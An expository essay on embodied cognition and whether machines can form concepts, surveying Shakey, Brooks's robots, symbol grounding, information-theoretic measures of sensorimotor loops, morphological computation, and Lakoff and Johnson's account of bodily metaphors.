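# Embodied cognition and concept formation in machines

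## What it means to say that concepts depend on a body

Embodied cognition is a research program in psychology, philosophy, neuroscience, linguistics and robotics. Its supporters hold that an agent's body, and the way the agent moves through its surroundings, affect how it thinks, and that a theory of the brain alone will miss this. They agree on little else. The program took shape in the 1980s, and *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026), a recent encyclopedia survey, describes it as a reaction against the view that everything essential to thinking happens in the brain. If a body shapes what its owner can think, then a program with no body, or a robot with wheels and a camera, may form concepts unlike ours, or none.

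### A cup on a table

A person sees a cup from one side, reaches out, closes a hand around it, lifts it and drinks. The brain is the controller, the part of an agent that turns signals from the senses into commands to the moving parts. In a robot, the controller is a program or a neural network. Morphology is the shape and materials of the body, including the kind and placement of its sensors and moving parts. The morphology that matters for the cup includes two forward-facing eyes, a thumb that can press against the fingers, and skin that registers heat and slipping.

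When a person leans over a cup of coffee, the rim, which looked like a thin ellipse, widens toward a circle and the coffee comes into view. When their fingers close around the cup, pressure on the skin rises and the hand stops squeezing. This cycle, in which movement changes what an agent senses and what it senses guides its next movement, is called the sensorimotor loop. Embodiment means having a body whose form and movement affect behavior or thought. A laptop's casing doesn't make it embodied in this sense, because a different casing wouldn't change what its software does.

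The same person would also drink from a mug, a paper cup or a jam jar. These objects make up a category, which is a set of things that an agent treats alike. A concept is the mental or internal state by which an agent sorts things into a category and reasons about them. An automatic door treats people, dogs and shopping carts alike, so it has a category of sorts, but it has no concept of them because it cannot reason about them. Someone with the concept of a cup can work out that a cracked one will leak, or think about a cup that broke ten years ago.

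Philosophers dispute what kind of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes three views, on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The definition above treats concepts as mental representations, which is the default position in cognitive science. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might just be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The choice of view affects the wording of a question about bodies more than its substance. For example, one could ask whether a handless agent can have the same internal state as a person, or whether it can have the same ability.

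Researchers generally agree that people learn about cups partly by holding them, but they disagree about how much of that experience remains part of the concept once it is learned, and whether an agent that had never held anything could form the same concept.

### Shakey and the view that thinking is computation

Embodied cognition opposed the view that thinking is computation over symbols. A symbol here is a token, such as a word or a string of digits, whose form has no natural connection with what it stands for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, theories of this kind share an outline in which the senses turn light or sound into a symbolic expression, the nervous system transforms the expression step by step according to rules, and an output results, such as a sentence or the solution to a puzzle. The body supplies the inputs and carries out the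 outputs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, critics object that such theories look almost exclusively at an organism's internal processes and so leave out how its physical structure makes some interactions with the environment possible and prevents others.

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot based on the computational approach, between 1966 and 1972. It was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, and it could act on a typed instruction such as "push the block off the platform." *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes how it worked. Shakey was a motorized cart with a television camera, a range-finder and wire "cat-whisker" touch sensors, linked by radio to a large computer. Its software was built around a model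 of the world, a store of information about rooms and objects that every other routine could read and change. Vision programs located objects and entered them in the model. A planning program called STRIPS then combined ready-made actions, such as going to a place or pushing something, into a sequence that should reach the goal. Another program ran the sequence and checked its progress.

Shakey's team regarded the body as a side issue. In its 1966 plan, the team called the engineering of limbs and delicate grasping "irrelevant", because writing programs to control even a very simple vehicle already raised hard problems in artificial intelligence. But what Shakey could pick out as an object depended on its particular sensors. The engineers simplified its surroundings to suit its camera, with plain floor tiles, light walls, and blocks and wedges in uniform paint. At first they painted some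 surfaces black so that edges would stand out, but black reflected too little light for the range-finder. They switched to red, which looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough.

Shakey was also very slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that on a very good day it could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was because Shakey and similar robots spent most of their computing time on perception and on building a model of the room, and relatively little on planning or acting (*Intelligence Without Reason*, 1991). The planner then worked on the model and could ignore the room. Experimenters sometimes secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks during a run. The robot did not register the move when it happened, and detected it later only if it affected the task.

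### Brooks's robots

Brooks proposed dropping the central model instead. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) writes that "the world is its own best model." The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs only to sense the right things often enough. Brooks called the underlying claim the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's internal representations must be anchored in the physical world through sensors and moving parts.

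The robot Allen had a controller with three layers, each of which connected sensing to movement. The lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. The second layer generated a random heading about every ten seconds. The third picked out distant places and steered toward them, overriding the random wandering while the avoidance layer kept working. Allen could cross a cluttered room even though nobody had written a plan for doing so. A later robot, Herbert, roamed the MIT laboratory, avoided furniture and people, and collected empty soda cans.

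Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he concluded that moving about and sensing a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that reason and language come fairly easily afterward. He acknowledged that the same dates could support starting with symbols, since progress sped up once they arrived, but he replied that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than his.

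That is good evidence about crossing a room but weaker evidence about concepts. Herbert reacted to every wall in the same way, so by the definition above it had a category of walls, but it did not reason about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the standard worries. People think about unicorns, and about what would happen if they sawed through a tree in a certain direction, when no object is present to serve as its own model. An animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out how to get from B to C, seems to need some internal record of where the three places are relative to one another. Critics also doubt that the robots did without representations, since their layers exchanged signals that amount to "go ahead" or "stop." Brooks himself described Allen's repulsive forces as an internal representation. He had shown that a complete central model in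 symbols was unnecessary, which is a narrower result than the slogan suggests.

### Three theses, and a scone

People confuse arguments like Brooks's with quite different claims about the body. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro distinguishes three. The conceptualization thesis holds that the body limits which concepts its owner can acquire, so agents with different bodies would understand the world differently. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson are its best-known early defenders. The replacement thesis holds that cognitive science should replace the ideas of symbol, representation and inference with ones better suited to creatures with bodies. The constitution thesis holds that the body, and perhaps some of its surroundings, is literally part of the thinking process as well as a cause of it.

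Conceptualization and constitution are the theses that matter for concepts in machines. Replacement is a proposal about how scientists should describe minds. A person can reject it and still accept conceptualization, because thinking might be computation over symbols while the body determines which symbols an agent acquires. Brooks's robots bear mainly on replacement, which is one reason their success leaves the question of machine concepts open.

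A process has a constitutive role in thinking if it is part of the thinking, rather than just a cause of it. The Stanford entry explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Newen and Gallagher contrast a car's motor with its fuel. The motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel is needed for driving, and a car with an empty tank is still a car.

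The claim that concepts depend on a body can mean that people need a body to form them, or that bodily activity is part of the concepts themselves. Showing that people could never have formed the concept of a cup without hands would not by itself show that hands or their movements are part of the concept, just as a scone needs heat to rise but heat is not an ingredient. If hands are only a cause, a machine might acquire the concept another way, such as from video, text, or a copy of another machine's memory. If bodily activity is part of the concept, a machine without it lacks that part, however well it talks about cups. Philosophers disagree about how to tell which is the case.

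### How symbols get their meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a separate argument, about meaning, for the importance of the outside world. Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how a system that handles symbols purely by their shape could have any grounding of its own, beyond the meanings its human users read into it.

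Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, never to anything the learner understands. The task is very hard for a person who already speaks another language, though code-breakers manage something like it by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese this way as a first language, and he took that to be the position of a mind made only of symbols. He held that more text would not help, and in a footnote he extended the claim to all of Chinese literature and anything else that people can write down in symbols. The claim has become a current issue because language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, learn from this kind of material.

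Defenders of the symbolic view replied that symbols need only be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining thought. In his own proposal, an agent first stores copies of what reaches its sense organs, such as the many outlines that horses cast on the eye. It then learns to filter these for the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to the output of that filter. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the agent can learn new concepts from descriptions. If it knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognize a zebra the first time it sees one.

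People who cite Harnad's argument about grounding often omit two limits on it. Harnad presented grounding as a problem for models of the human mind. He said that, strictly speaking, it was not a problem for artificial intelligence in general, because a program can be useful without having meanings of its own, though he suspected that grounding would improve robots and machine vision. He also set motor skills aside, while granting that they were no doubt as important as the senses. His scheme therefore requires sensors and a history of learning, but not hands or a human-shaped body.

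### Four questions that people run together

The claim that concepts depend on the body can be an answer to any of four questions, and evidence for one answer is often mistaken for evidence for another.

1. Does a body change the information a learner gets? Eyes show that it can. In humans the two eyes' fields of view overlap across roughly 135 degrees, which gives good depth perception over a wide area. A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head. Each covers 200 degrees or more, and the two overlap by only 65 to 80, so the horse sees almost all the way around itself and judges depth much less well outside the overlap. Newen and Gallagher offer this as a case of the body shaping perception. Whether horses also have different concepts as a result is a further matter.

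2. Is the body a cause of concepts or a part of them? This is the scone again. Someone may hold that every human concept bears traces of human hands and eyes, and still regard hands and eyes as the oven.

3. Do human-like categories need a human-like body? Two agents can sort things alike for different reasons. A robot with a suction gripper might put mugs and jam jars together because both hold liquid, as a person does, or because both have smooth sides that the gripper can hold. The first sorting would carry over to a leather flask and the second might not, so a test on mugs and jars alone cannot tell the two robots apart.

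4. Does any concept need a body at all? A yes here is compatible with a no to the question about human-like bodies, since a body of some very different kind might be enough. There are also cases in between, such as a camera fixed to a wall, which senses and never moves. And the answer may vary from concept to concept: "cup" and "heavy" look like better candidates for needing a body than "prime number" does.

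## The view that the body shapes the information a controller receives

A horse and a person standing side by side get different information from the same field because their eyes are in different places. In the 2000s, Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich and his fellow roboticists made a stronger claim, that a moving body puts order into the signals its sensors pick up, and that this order makes the controller's work easier. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2007) extended the idea to thought, arguing that the kinds of thoughts people can have depend on the shape and materials of their bodies. The case for this conclusion starts with a small, measurable effect, the change that a movement makes in a stream of sensor readings.

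### From a movement to a lesson

In *Self-Organization, Embodiment, and Biologically Inspired Robotics*, Pfeifer, Lungarella and Iida (2007) describe how movement changes sensory input, using grasping a cup as one example. The brain sends a motor command, muscles contract and the hand moves. When the hand meets the cup, the cup pushes back, which increases pressure on the bones, puts a twisting force on the joints and flattens the skin of the fingertips. Meanwhile, the hand hides part of the cup from view, and receptors in the skin respond to its warmth while those in the muscles and joints respond to the new position of the fingers. These changes happen together because one movement caused them all.

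Pfeifer's group uses the term information structure for regularities of this kind, such as touch signals that start whenever the image of the hand reaches the image of the cup. In *On the Information Theoretic Implications of Embodiment*, Pfeifer, Lungarella and colleagues (2007) argue that this structure does not exist until the agent acts. Agents produce part of their own information by moving, which the group calls information self-structuring. The group therefore rejects the view that information is already "out there", ready for the brain to load. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1896 that seeing begins with the act of looking and not with a sensation of light.

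Finally, the structure that a body gives to sensory information can make learning easier. Ten touch receptors that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible joint states. If the shape of the hand makes all ten switch on together whenever it closes on something, only two of those states ever occur, and a learner has far fewer to distinguish. A learner that has linked sight with touch can also use one to predict the other, for example by judging roughly how a glass will feel from how it looks. Pfeifer and colleagues point to infants, who look at objects, grasp them, put them in their mouths and throw them on the floor, and can later sort objects by sight alone. The researchers infer that the infants have learned to predict touch from sight. That is plausible, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it, because infants' eyesight also improves over the same months.

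On this view, the body makes some things easy to learn. Fingers close more readily than they bend backward, and the fingertips are dense with touch receptors, so an infant's hand often closes on objects and receives detailed touch information when it does. The arm's natural movements carry the hand toward the front and center of the body. An infant who has grabbed a toy therefore tends to bring it into view, and so sees and feels it at the same time without planning to.

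### The fly's eye

The placement of sensors can reduce the processing a controller has to do. Hoffmann and Pfeifer give the example of the house fly's compound eye, whose facets sit closer together at the front than at the sides. The spacing differs because, as a fly moves forward, objects beside it sweep across its view faster than objects almost straight ahead.

Suppose the fly travels in a straight line at speed v, and an object lies at distance r, at an angle φ from the heading. Only the part of the fly's motion at right angles to the line of sight shifts the object across the view, and that part is v · sin φ. Dividing by the distance gives the speed at which the object crosses the view:

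angular speed = (v / r) · sin φ

With v = 1 m/s and r = 1 m, an object at 90° crosses the view at one radian per second, or about 57° per second. An object at 30° crosses at half that speed, about 29° per second.

Flies detect motion with small circuits that delay the signal from one facet and compare it with the signal from a neighboring facet. Each circuit therefore responds best to one particular crossing time. In an eye with even gaps of 1°, an object would take about 35 milliseconds to cross a gap at 30° but only about 17 milliseconds at 90°, so the circuits at the front and the side would need different delays. If the gap is 1° at 30° and 2° at 90°, the object takes about 35 milliseconds in both places. Copies of one motion detector then respond consistently across the whole eye, and the nervous system doesn't need to correct their output.

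The calculations assume straight flight past objects that are all equally far away. Beside a long wall, points nearer the heading are farther away, so angular speed varies with the square of the sine of the angle from the heading, and the gap at 30° would have to be a quarter of the gap at 90°, not half. The best spacing therefore depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its speed. The advantage also disappears when the animal flies sideways.

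Lukas Lichtensteiger, at Zurich, tested the principle on a robot called the Eyebot. It had sixteen narrow tubes with a light sensor at the inner end of each, and a motor could turn each tube separately about a shared axis. The robot's task was to keep a constant distance from an obstacle at its side. Lichtensteiger used artificial evolution, a procedure that tries out variants and keeps the best, to change the directions of the tubes. He left the controller unchanged, so the improvement in the robot's performance must have come from the eye. The tubes ended up denser at the front than at the sides.

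In a similar case involving touch, Damian and colleagues covered a single force sensor with silicone skin. With flat skin, the sensor did not detect an object sliding across it. Adding ridges made the sliding object produce regular peaks in the signal. The number of peaks per second was proportional to the object's speed and inversely proportional to the distance between ridges. At 40 millimeters per second over ridges 4 millimeters apart, for example, there should be about ten peaks a second. A robot hand with this skin could use one crude sensor to detect that an object was slipping and measure how fast.

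### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

The order is easy to see in these examples. To compare whole streams of camera images, researchers use three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a signal. If a signal X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

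in bits. A pixel that takes sixteen brightness levels equally often has an entropy of 4 bits. One that stays at the same level has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Mutual information is zero when two signals are independent. Two neighboring pixels that are each on half the time, and always on together, share 1 bit. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot separate the effect of a motor on a camera from the effect of the camera on the motor.

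Transfer entropy adds the direction. It measures how much the present value of Y improves a prediction of the next value of X, beyond the prediction that X's own present value allows. With x′ for the next value of X,

T(Y → X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) · log₂ [ p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. Imagine a camera that a motor points at one of two spots at each moment, with a coin toss deciding which. A lamp stands at one of the spots. The present image doesn't help to predict the next one, so p(x′ | x) is one half. The motor command settles the matter, so p(x′ | x, y) is 1. Every term in the sum then contains log₂ 2, and the transfer entropy from motor to camera is 1 bit.

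If the motor instead alternates strictly between the two spots, the present image already predicts the next one perfectly. The transfer entropy falls to zero, although the motor still causes every change in the image. Transfer entropy measures how much one signal improves the prediction of another, so it often indicates causation but sometimes misses it.

### Three robots and a replayed movement

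Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, applied these measures to three robots with different bodies. Roboto was a small humanoid torso on a pedestal, with a camera in its movable head and a red ball at the end of its left arm. Strider walked on four legs in a tub about a meter wide that held red and blue blocks. Madame was a simulated one-eyed wheeled vehicle that drove among floating red spheres. All three had the same kind of visual system, which gave each color a weight, found the spot in the image with the highest weighted color, and turned the camera toward it. For Roboto and Madame, the researchers set the weight of red to one and the other weights to zero.

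Roboto's arm followed a program that moved the ball to a new random position every ten time steps, or about once a second, and the head turned to bring the ball back to the center of the image. In a comparison condition, Lungarella and Sporns replaced the head's live motor signal with one they had recorded earlier. The head's movements kept the same statistics but no longer depended on where the ball was, because the camera no longer guided the motor.

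With the loop intact, entropy fell near the center of the image and mutual information between pixels rose. Integration, which extends mutual information to a whole group of pixels, also rose there, as did complexity, which is high when the parts of a system differ from one another but still depend on one another. All four effects were much weaker with replayed movements. Transfer entropy showed that the camera image predicted the head's movement one time step later, and that the head's movement predicted the image one step after that. Replay nearly eliminated the image's influence on the head. Some of the head's influence on the image remained, because turning the camera shifts the whole scene whether or not the turn has a purpose.

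The drop in entropy at the center follows almost directly from the design, because a program that keeps a red ball in the middle of the picture will make the middle predictable. The replay nevertheless shows that the movements alone were not enough and had to respond to the ball.

The peak transfer entropy from image to head fell as the ball jumped less often. It was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 time steps, and 0.28, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05 bits at intervals of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. When the ball didn't move at all, Lungarella and Sporns measured no significant transfer, although the robot was looking straight at it. A high value therefore means that the surroundings keep changing and the robot keeps responding, not that the robot has a good view of an object.

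Strider learned from a simulated taste sensor. When the robot came close to a block and looked down at it, the sensor gave a pleasant or unpleasant signal depending on the block's color, and the signal raised or lowered the weight of that color. During the first 3,000 time steps, red was pleasant, the robot approached red blocks, and transfer entropy from the red pixels to the head motors peaked at 0.449 bits. Lungarella and Sporns then switched the tastes. By about step 4,000, blue had become the dominant color, and the flow from the red pixels had weakened while the flow from the blue pixels rose to a peak of 0.412 bits. These figures come from one representative run of about 13 minutes. They show that experience can change how information flows through a body that stays the same.

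In the experiment with Madame, Lungarella and Sporns changed the robot's body and kept its controller the same. Its simulated retina had 18 rings of sensors. The density of sensors along a line from the center was proportional to 1/(r + a), where r is the distance from the center and a is an adjustable number. With a = 0.25, the sensors at the center are 41 times as dense as those ten units out. With a = 256, the ratio is about 1.04, so the spacing is nearly even. Lungarella and Sporns tried fourteen values of a from 1/32 to 256. The robot behaved in much the same way throughout, but more information flowed between the center of its retina and its wheels, in both directions, when a was below 0.25 than when it was above 2. Crowding the sensors into the center magnifies the small region where the target sits, so a slight movement changes many readings.

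This simulation is the cleanest evidence that morphology alters information flow, since only the eye differed. But it had one simple task, in which the controller always brought the target to the place where the sensors were densest. An eye and its movements have to suit each other. Martinez and colleagues, whose work Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe, found the same with a two-camera head. The images gained structure when both cameras turned to fix on the same object, but they had no more structure than with random movement when one camera tracked the object and the other copied its movements.

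Lungarella and Sporns warned that records of signals over time can't establish causation by themselves, because a hidden factor may drive two signals that appear related. They relied on the replay experiment because it intervened in the loop. In this work, they didn't test whether a learner trained on the live images would learn faster than one trained on the replayed images.

### Bodies that do the controller's work

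The body can also contribute to behavior without going through the senses. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or controller. Gravity supplies the power, and the lengths and weights of the legs and the curve of the feet produce the gait. Engineers at Cornell later added small motors so that such a machine could walk on level ground. Its sensors detected only contact with the floor, and its motor commands were either on or off, once per step. For its weight and the distance covered, it used about as much mechanical energy as a person. Honda's humanoid Asimo, which controlled its joints throughout each step, used about thirty times as much.

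In 2010, Brown and colleagues built a robot gripper that has a bag of ground coffee instead of fingers. The bag flows around an object, a pump sucks out the air, and the grains lock together. The gripper can lift steel springs and raw eggs. Its controller needs no information about the object's shape, so it can pick up an egg without a category for eggs. A well-designed body can make a task easier to learn, and it can also remove a reason to form a concept.

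Pfeifer's group called this kind of help morphological computation. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, tried to measure it. They let w stand for the state of the body and its surroundings together, a for the controller's action, and w′ for the next state, and asked how much w helps to predict w′ when one already knows a:

contribution = ( 1 / log |W| ) · Σ p(w′, w, a) · log [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a) ]

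Here |W| is the number of possible states, and the result runs from 0 (no contribution from body and surroundings) to 1. They also tried a second score, which starts at 1 and subtracts the effect of the action. The two scores differ when the action follows exactly from the present state, because the data then can't show whether the state or the action produced the next state. For a pendulum under constant noise-free control, the second score was near 1 and the first near 0. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, later proposed counting only the information about the next state that the present state carries and the action does not. All these scores combine the body with its surroundings, so they can't separate the contribution of a slope from that of the legs.

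### Does a body compute?

The word "computation" is itself disputed. Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Informational Embodiment*, take it seriously, treating the body as a noisy communication channel with limited capacity that carries information in through the sensors and out through the motors. Engineers have known since Shannon how to send precise messages through unreliable channels by coding the messages well, and Pitti and colleagues propose that bodies do something similar. The human eye has about 120 million light receptors, but the optic nerve that carries their signals has only about a million fibers, so the signal must lose much of its redundancy on the way.

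Their simplest example compares motors. A motor with R_X distinguishable positions matches k cruder motors with R_Y positions each when

log R_X = k · log R_Y

One motor with 1,024 positions has as many states as ten on-off motors in a chain (2¹⁰) or a hand-like device with five motors of four positions each (4⁵). Adding crude parts multiplies the number of states, and Pitti and colleagues conclude that soft bodies with many imprecise parts should in the long run outperform rigid robots with a few precise ones. Contact with objects reduces the number of states. A gripper with three fingers that can each take three positions has 27 states when empty, but may have only 3 when it holds something, because the object makes the fingers' positions depend on one another.

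The equation counts states but does not account for where they lie. Ten switches in a chain give 1,024 arm shapes, but the arm's geometry determines whether those shapes evenly cover the places the arm needs to reach. Pitti and colleagues use "accuracy" and "information" as synonyms in this example, and the equivalence holds only in that sense.

Matej Hoffmann, Pfeifer's co-author in 2012, objected to extending these ideas from the senses to movement and to the design of bodies and controllers. In *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) argues that the role of bodies is to act on the physical world, and that animals evolved nervous systems to do the computing. He considers it a metaphor to say that a body "offloads" computation from the brain. McGeer's machine is "pure physics walking", and anyone who says that it computes has to say the same of every physical process. Hoffmann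 recalls that Inman Harvey, an artificial-life researcher, once told Pfeifer after a lecture that he agreed with all of it but would call it "morphological non-computation". People have used a few physical systems as computers, including soft structures modeled on octopus arms whose wobbling emulates mathematical systems, but Hoffmann regards these as demonstrations without practical use so far.

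Hoffmann also has two objections to the engineering. The method that Pitti and colleagues favor would remove redundancy, but redundancy in the muscles and joints lets an animal reach for something in another way when the usual way fails. Counting states also breaks a continuous interaction into steps and loses much of what matters about it. Hoffmann would instead describe bodies with equations of motion, as McGeer did, and train controllers directly on success at the task. As a test, he asks whether information theory could explain a walking machine like McGeer's or be used to design one.

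The two sides are closer on the senses than on movement. Hoffmann grants that evolution has placed and shaped receptors so that they preprocess what an animal picks up, and that cutting redundancy in sensory signals seems useful. The fly's eye works as described whether or not one says that it computes. In 2012, Hoffmann and Pfeifer had themselves written that motor actions are physical and not computational, though relevant to computation. Whether one uses the word "computation" matters more for deciding whether the body is a part of thinking or a cause of it. If the spacing of facets is a step in a computation, there is a ready argument for counting the eye as part of the fly's information processing, but if the spacing only changes the signals that enter the computation, including the eye requires a different argument.

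### Structured input without a concept, or without a body

A robot can receive well-ordered signals without having a concept. Lungarella and Sporns used "information" in Shannon's sense, as a measure of statistical patterns regardless of what the patterns are about. The signal from a camera pointed at a blank wall also has very low entropy. Roboto kept its ball in view because the researchers had made red the only color it tracked, and it would have followed a red glove just as well. It had a category in a minimal sense, because it treated red things alike, but it couldn't infer anything from the fact that something was red.

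Hoffmann and Pfeifer left planning, abstract reasoning and language out of their account. They conceded that critics were right to ask whether results from simple tasks would scale up, even for robots that learn to tell objects apart by acting on them. To close this gap, they proposed forward models, which predict what an agent's sensors will pick up if it makes a certain movement. Fast-moving animals need such predictions because feedback from their senses arrives too late. If a forward model can also run while the body is still, the agent can try out an action without performing it and respond to something that isn't there. One robot used simulated driving of this kind to tell open passages from dead ends. This is closer to having a concept because it involves inference, but it is far from knowing that a cracked cup will leak.

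Pfeifer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that only embodied agents can simplify the sorting of objects by generating the right stimulation for themselves. They are right about generating the stimulation, but their claim doesn't settle who can learn from it afterward. Lungarella and Sporns calculated their measures from saved files. Those files contained the order that Roboto's movements had created, so a program with no camera or motors could have learned from them. Replaying the head's movements destroyed the order because the ball was no longer where it had been during the recording, but replaying the images would have preserved it.

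*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of regularity. Some regularities depend only on the body and its surroundings. When a head turns, the delay between a sound's arrival at the left and right ears changes in a fixed way, whoever or whatever turns the head. Buhrmann and colleagues call the set of these regularities the sensorimotor environment. An engineer who knows the body and the scene could in principle compute it and give the results to a program that has never moved. Other regularities arise only along the paths that an agent actually takes when its senses guide its movements, and they call the set of these paths the sensorimotor habitat. In one experiment, people wore a single light sensor on one hand, which vibrated when light struck it. They could judge how far away a lamp was only by sweeping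 the arm in an arc that kept the sensor on the lamp.

A learner without a body might well learn to judge distance from recordings of those sweeps, but it could not make a sweep of its own when a recording left the distance in doubt. How much this limits the learner depends on how good the recordings are and how many it has. People who take photographs and videos point the camera at what interests them and usually keep it near the middle of the frame, so a program that learns from these images benefits from the many choices that people with bodies have already made about where to look.

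## The view that human concepts carry the mark of the human body

Pfeifer's group argued from sensor signals up to thought, whereas George Lakoff and Mark Johnson started from the words that express thought. People say that prices rise, that a friend feels down and that a candidate is ahead in the polls, although prices, moods and votes have no position in space. Lakoff and Johnson took such phrases as evidence of how people think, and traced them back to the experience of living in an upright body with a front and a back. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reached a similar conclusion from a theory of how the brain stores what it perceives.

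### From races to elections

Lakoff and Johnson's argument begins with the observation that people understand most abstract concepts through metaphor, by applying what they know about something more familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the argument with the example of an adult explaining an election to a child by comparing it with a race. The candidates are the runners, a runner who starts too fast may tire, and some will try to trip the others.

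A child can understand something by comparing it to a race only if the child already understands races. If people understood every concept through another one, they would never understand anything, so they must grasp some concepts without metaphor. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *How Is Our Conceptual System Grounded?*, a chapter of *Metaphors We Live By*, propose that these are simple spatial concepts such as up, front, in and near. Their main example is up, because almost every movement a person makes changes the body's up-down position, maintains it or takes it into account. Up matters to people because they have to hold their bodies upright against gravity. Geometry doesn't require the concept, since three coordinates can locate a cup without any of them counting as "up".

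Lakoff and Johnson then extend the argument to abstract thought. Happiness tends to go with an erect posture, so people come to think of happiness as up. They also compare "Harry is in the kitchen", "Harry is in the Elks" (an American fraternal society) and "Harry is in love", and argue that "in" expresses a single concept in all three. People learn it from rooms, cups and their own bodies, which have an inside and an outside, and then apply it to clubs and emotions. In their view, people use the experience of standing in a kitchen to organize the vaguer experience of being in love because the first has clearer outlines, not because it is more basic.

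Patterns of inference also carry over from physical containers to abstract categories. If coffee is in a cup and the cup is in a box, then the coffee is in the box. People picture categories as containers too, with spaniels inside dogs and dogs inside mammals, so they can infer in the same way that Rex the spaniel is a mammal. For this reason Lakoff and Johnson (1999), in *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh*, hold that the body "shapes our very possibilities for conceptualization and categorization."

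The regress shows that people must have some concepts that don't rest on metaphor, but it doesn't show that these come from moving a body. They might instead be innate or, in a machine, built in by an engineer. Lakoff and Johnson need separate evidence that each one comes from the body, and their accounts of "up" and "front" are meant to supply it.

### Fronts, backs and a spherical being

People have a front, the side they see from and usually turn toward other people and the direction they are moving. According to Lakoff and Johnson, people project fronts onto other things. The front of a television is the side that people face when they use it, and the front of a car is the end that leads when it moves. A tree has no front of its own, so English speakers treat the side facing them as its front, while speakers of Hausa, a West African language, choose the side facing away.

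In 1980 Lakoff and Johnson asked what "up" could mean to a spherical being that lives outside any gravitational field and knows no other kind of life. They left the question open, but said the answer would depend on the being's culture as well as its physiology. By 1999 they were more definite, writing that if all the beings on Earth were identical stationary spheres that perceived equally well in every direction, "they would have no concepts of front or back."

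The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the claim is speculation because there are no such beings to test. The example also removes several things at once, since the spheres have no special side and never move. A rolling sphere would have a leading side, and people identify the front of a car by which side leads. Even a stationary sphere that watched traffic could notice that cars usually travel with the same end first, and use that end to predict where a car would go next. It would then have some concept of a car's front without having a front itself.

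Lakoff and Johnson could answer that an agent with a different body wouldn't have the human concept of a front, because its concept would lack the connection with facing and being faced. But that answer weakens the prediction from saying that such an agent can't acquire some human concepts at all to saying that it can pick out the same things, such as the fronts of cars, but associates different features with them.

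One of Lakoff and Johnson's own examples favors the weak prediction. Mixtec, a language of Mexico, uses words for body parts to describe many locations. A person on top of a hill is at the hill's "head", but a person on a roof is at the house's "animal-back", because a four-legged animal's back is horizontal, as a roof roughly is. Mixtec speakers don't have horizontal backs themselves, so they built this spatial concept from a body they had only observed.

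### Three machines

On Lakoff and Johnson's account, a program with no body has no posture, front or inside from which to learn the basic concepts. But they also write that people who have never been in a fistfight still think of arguments as battles, because their culture supplies the metaphor. If people can learn the concept of fighting from their culture, a program might learn it from text. Lakoff and Johnson would presumably reply that even peaceful people have pushed things and been pushed, and so have something to connect the words with. The question is then whether a program could also learn the concept of pushing from text.

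A robot on wheels would acquire only some of the basic concepts. It has a front if it usually drives in one direction, and it can bump into things and push them. On level floors it hardly moves up or down, so the concept of up should matter less to it than to a person, who risks falling over.

A robot's categories might also differ from human ones in how general they are. In the 1970s Brent Berlin, Eleanor Rosch and their colleagues found that people learn and use categories such as chair and car more easily than broader ones such as furniture or narrower ones such as rocking chair. Lakoff and Johnson explain this partly by movement. People sit on chairs and lie on beds, but they have no single way of using furniture. A robot vacuum cleaner makes much the same movements around the legs of chairs, tables and beds, so by this criterion its natural category might be "thing with legs". But movement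 is only one of Lakoff and Johnson's four criteria. Chairs also share an overall shape, people can picture a chair but not furniture in general, and they know more about chairs than about furniture. A robot with a good camera could respond to shape as people do.

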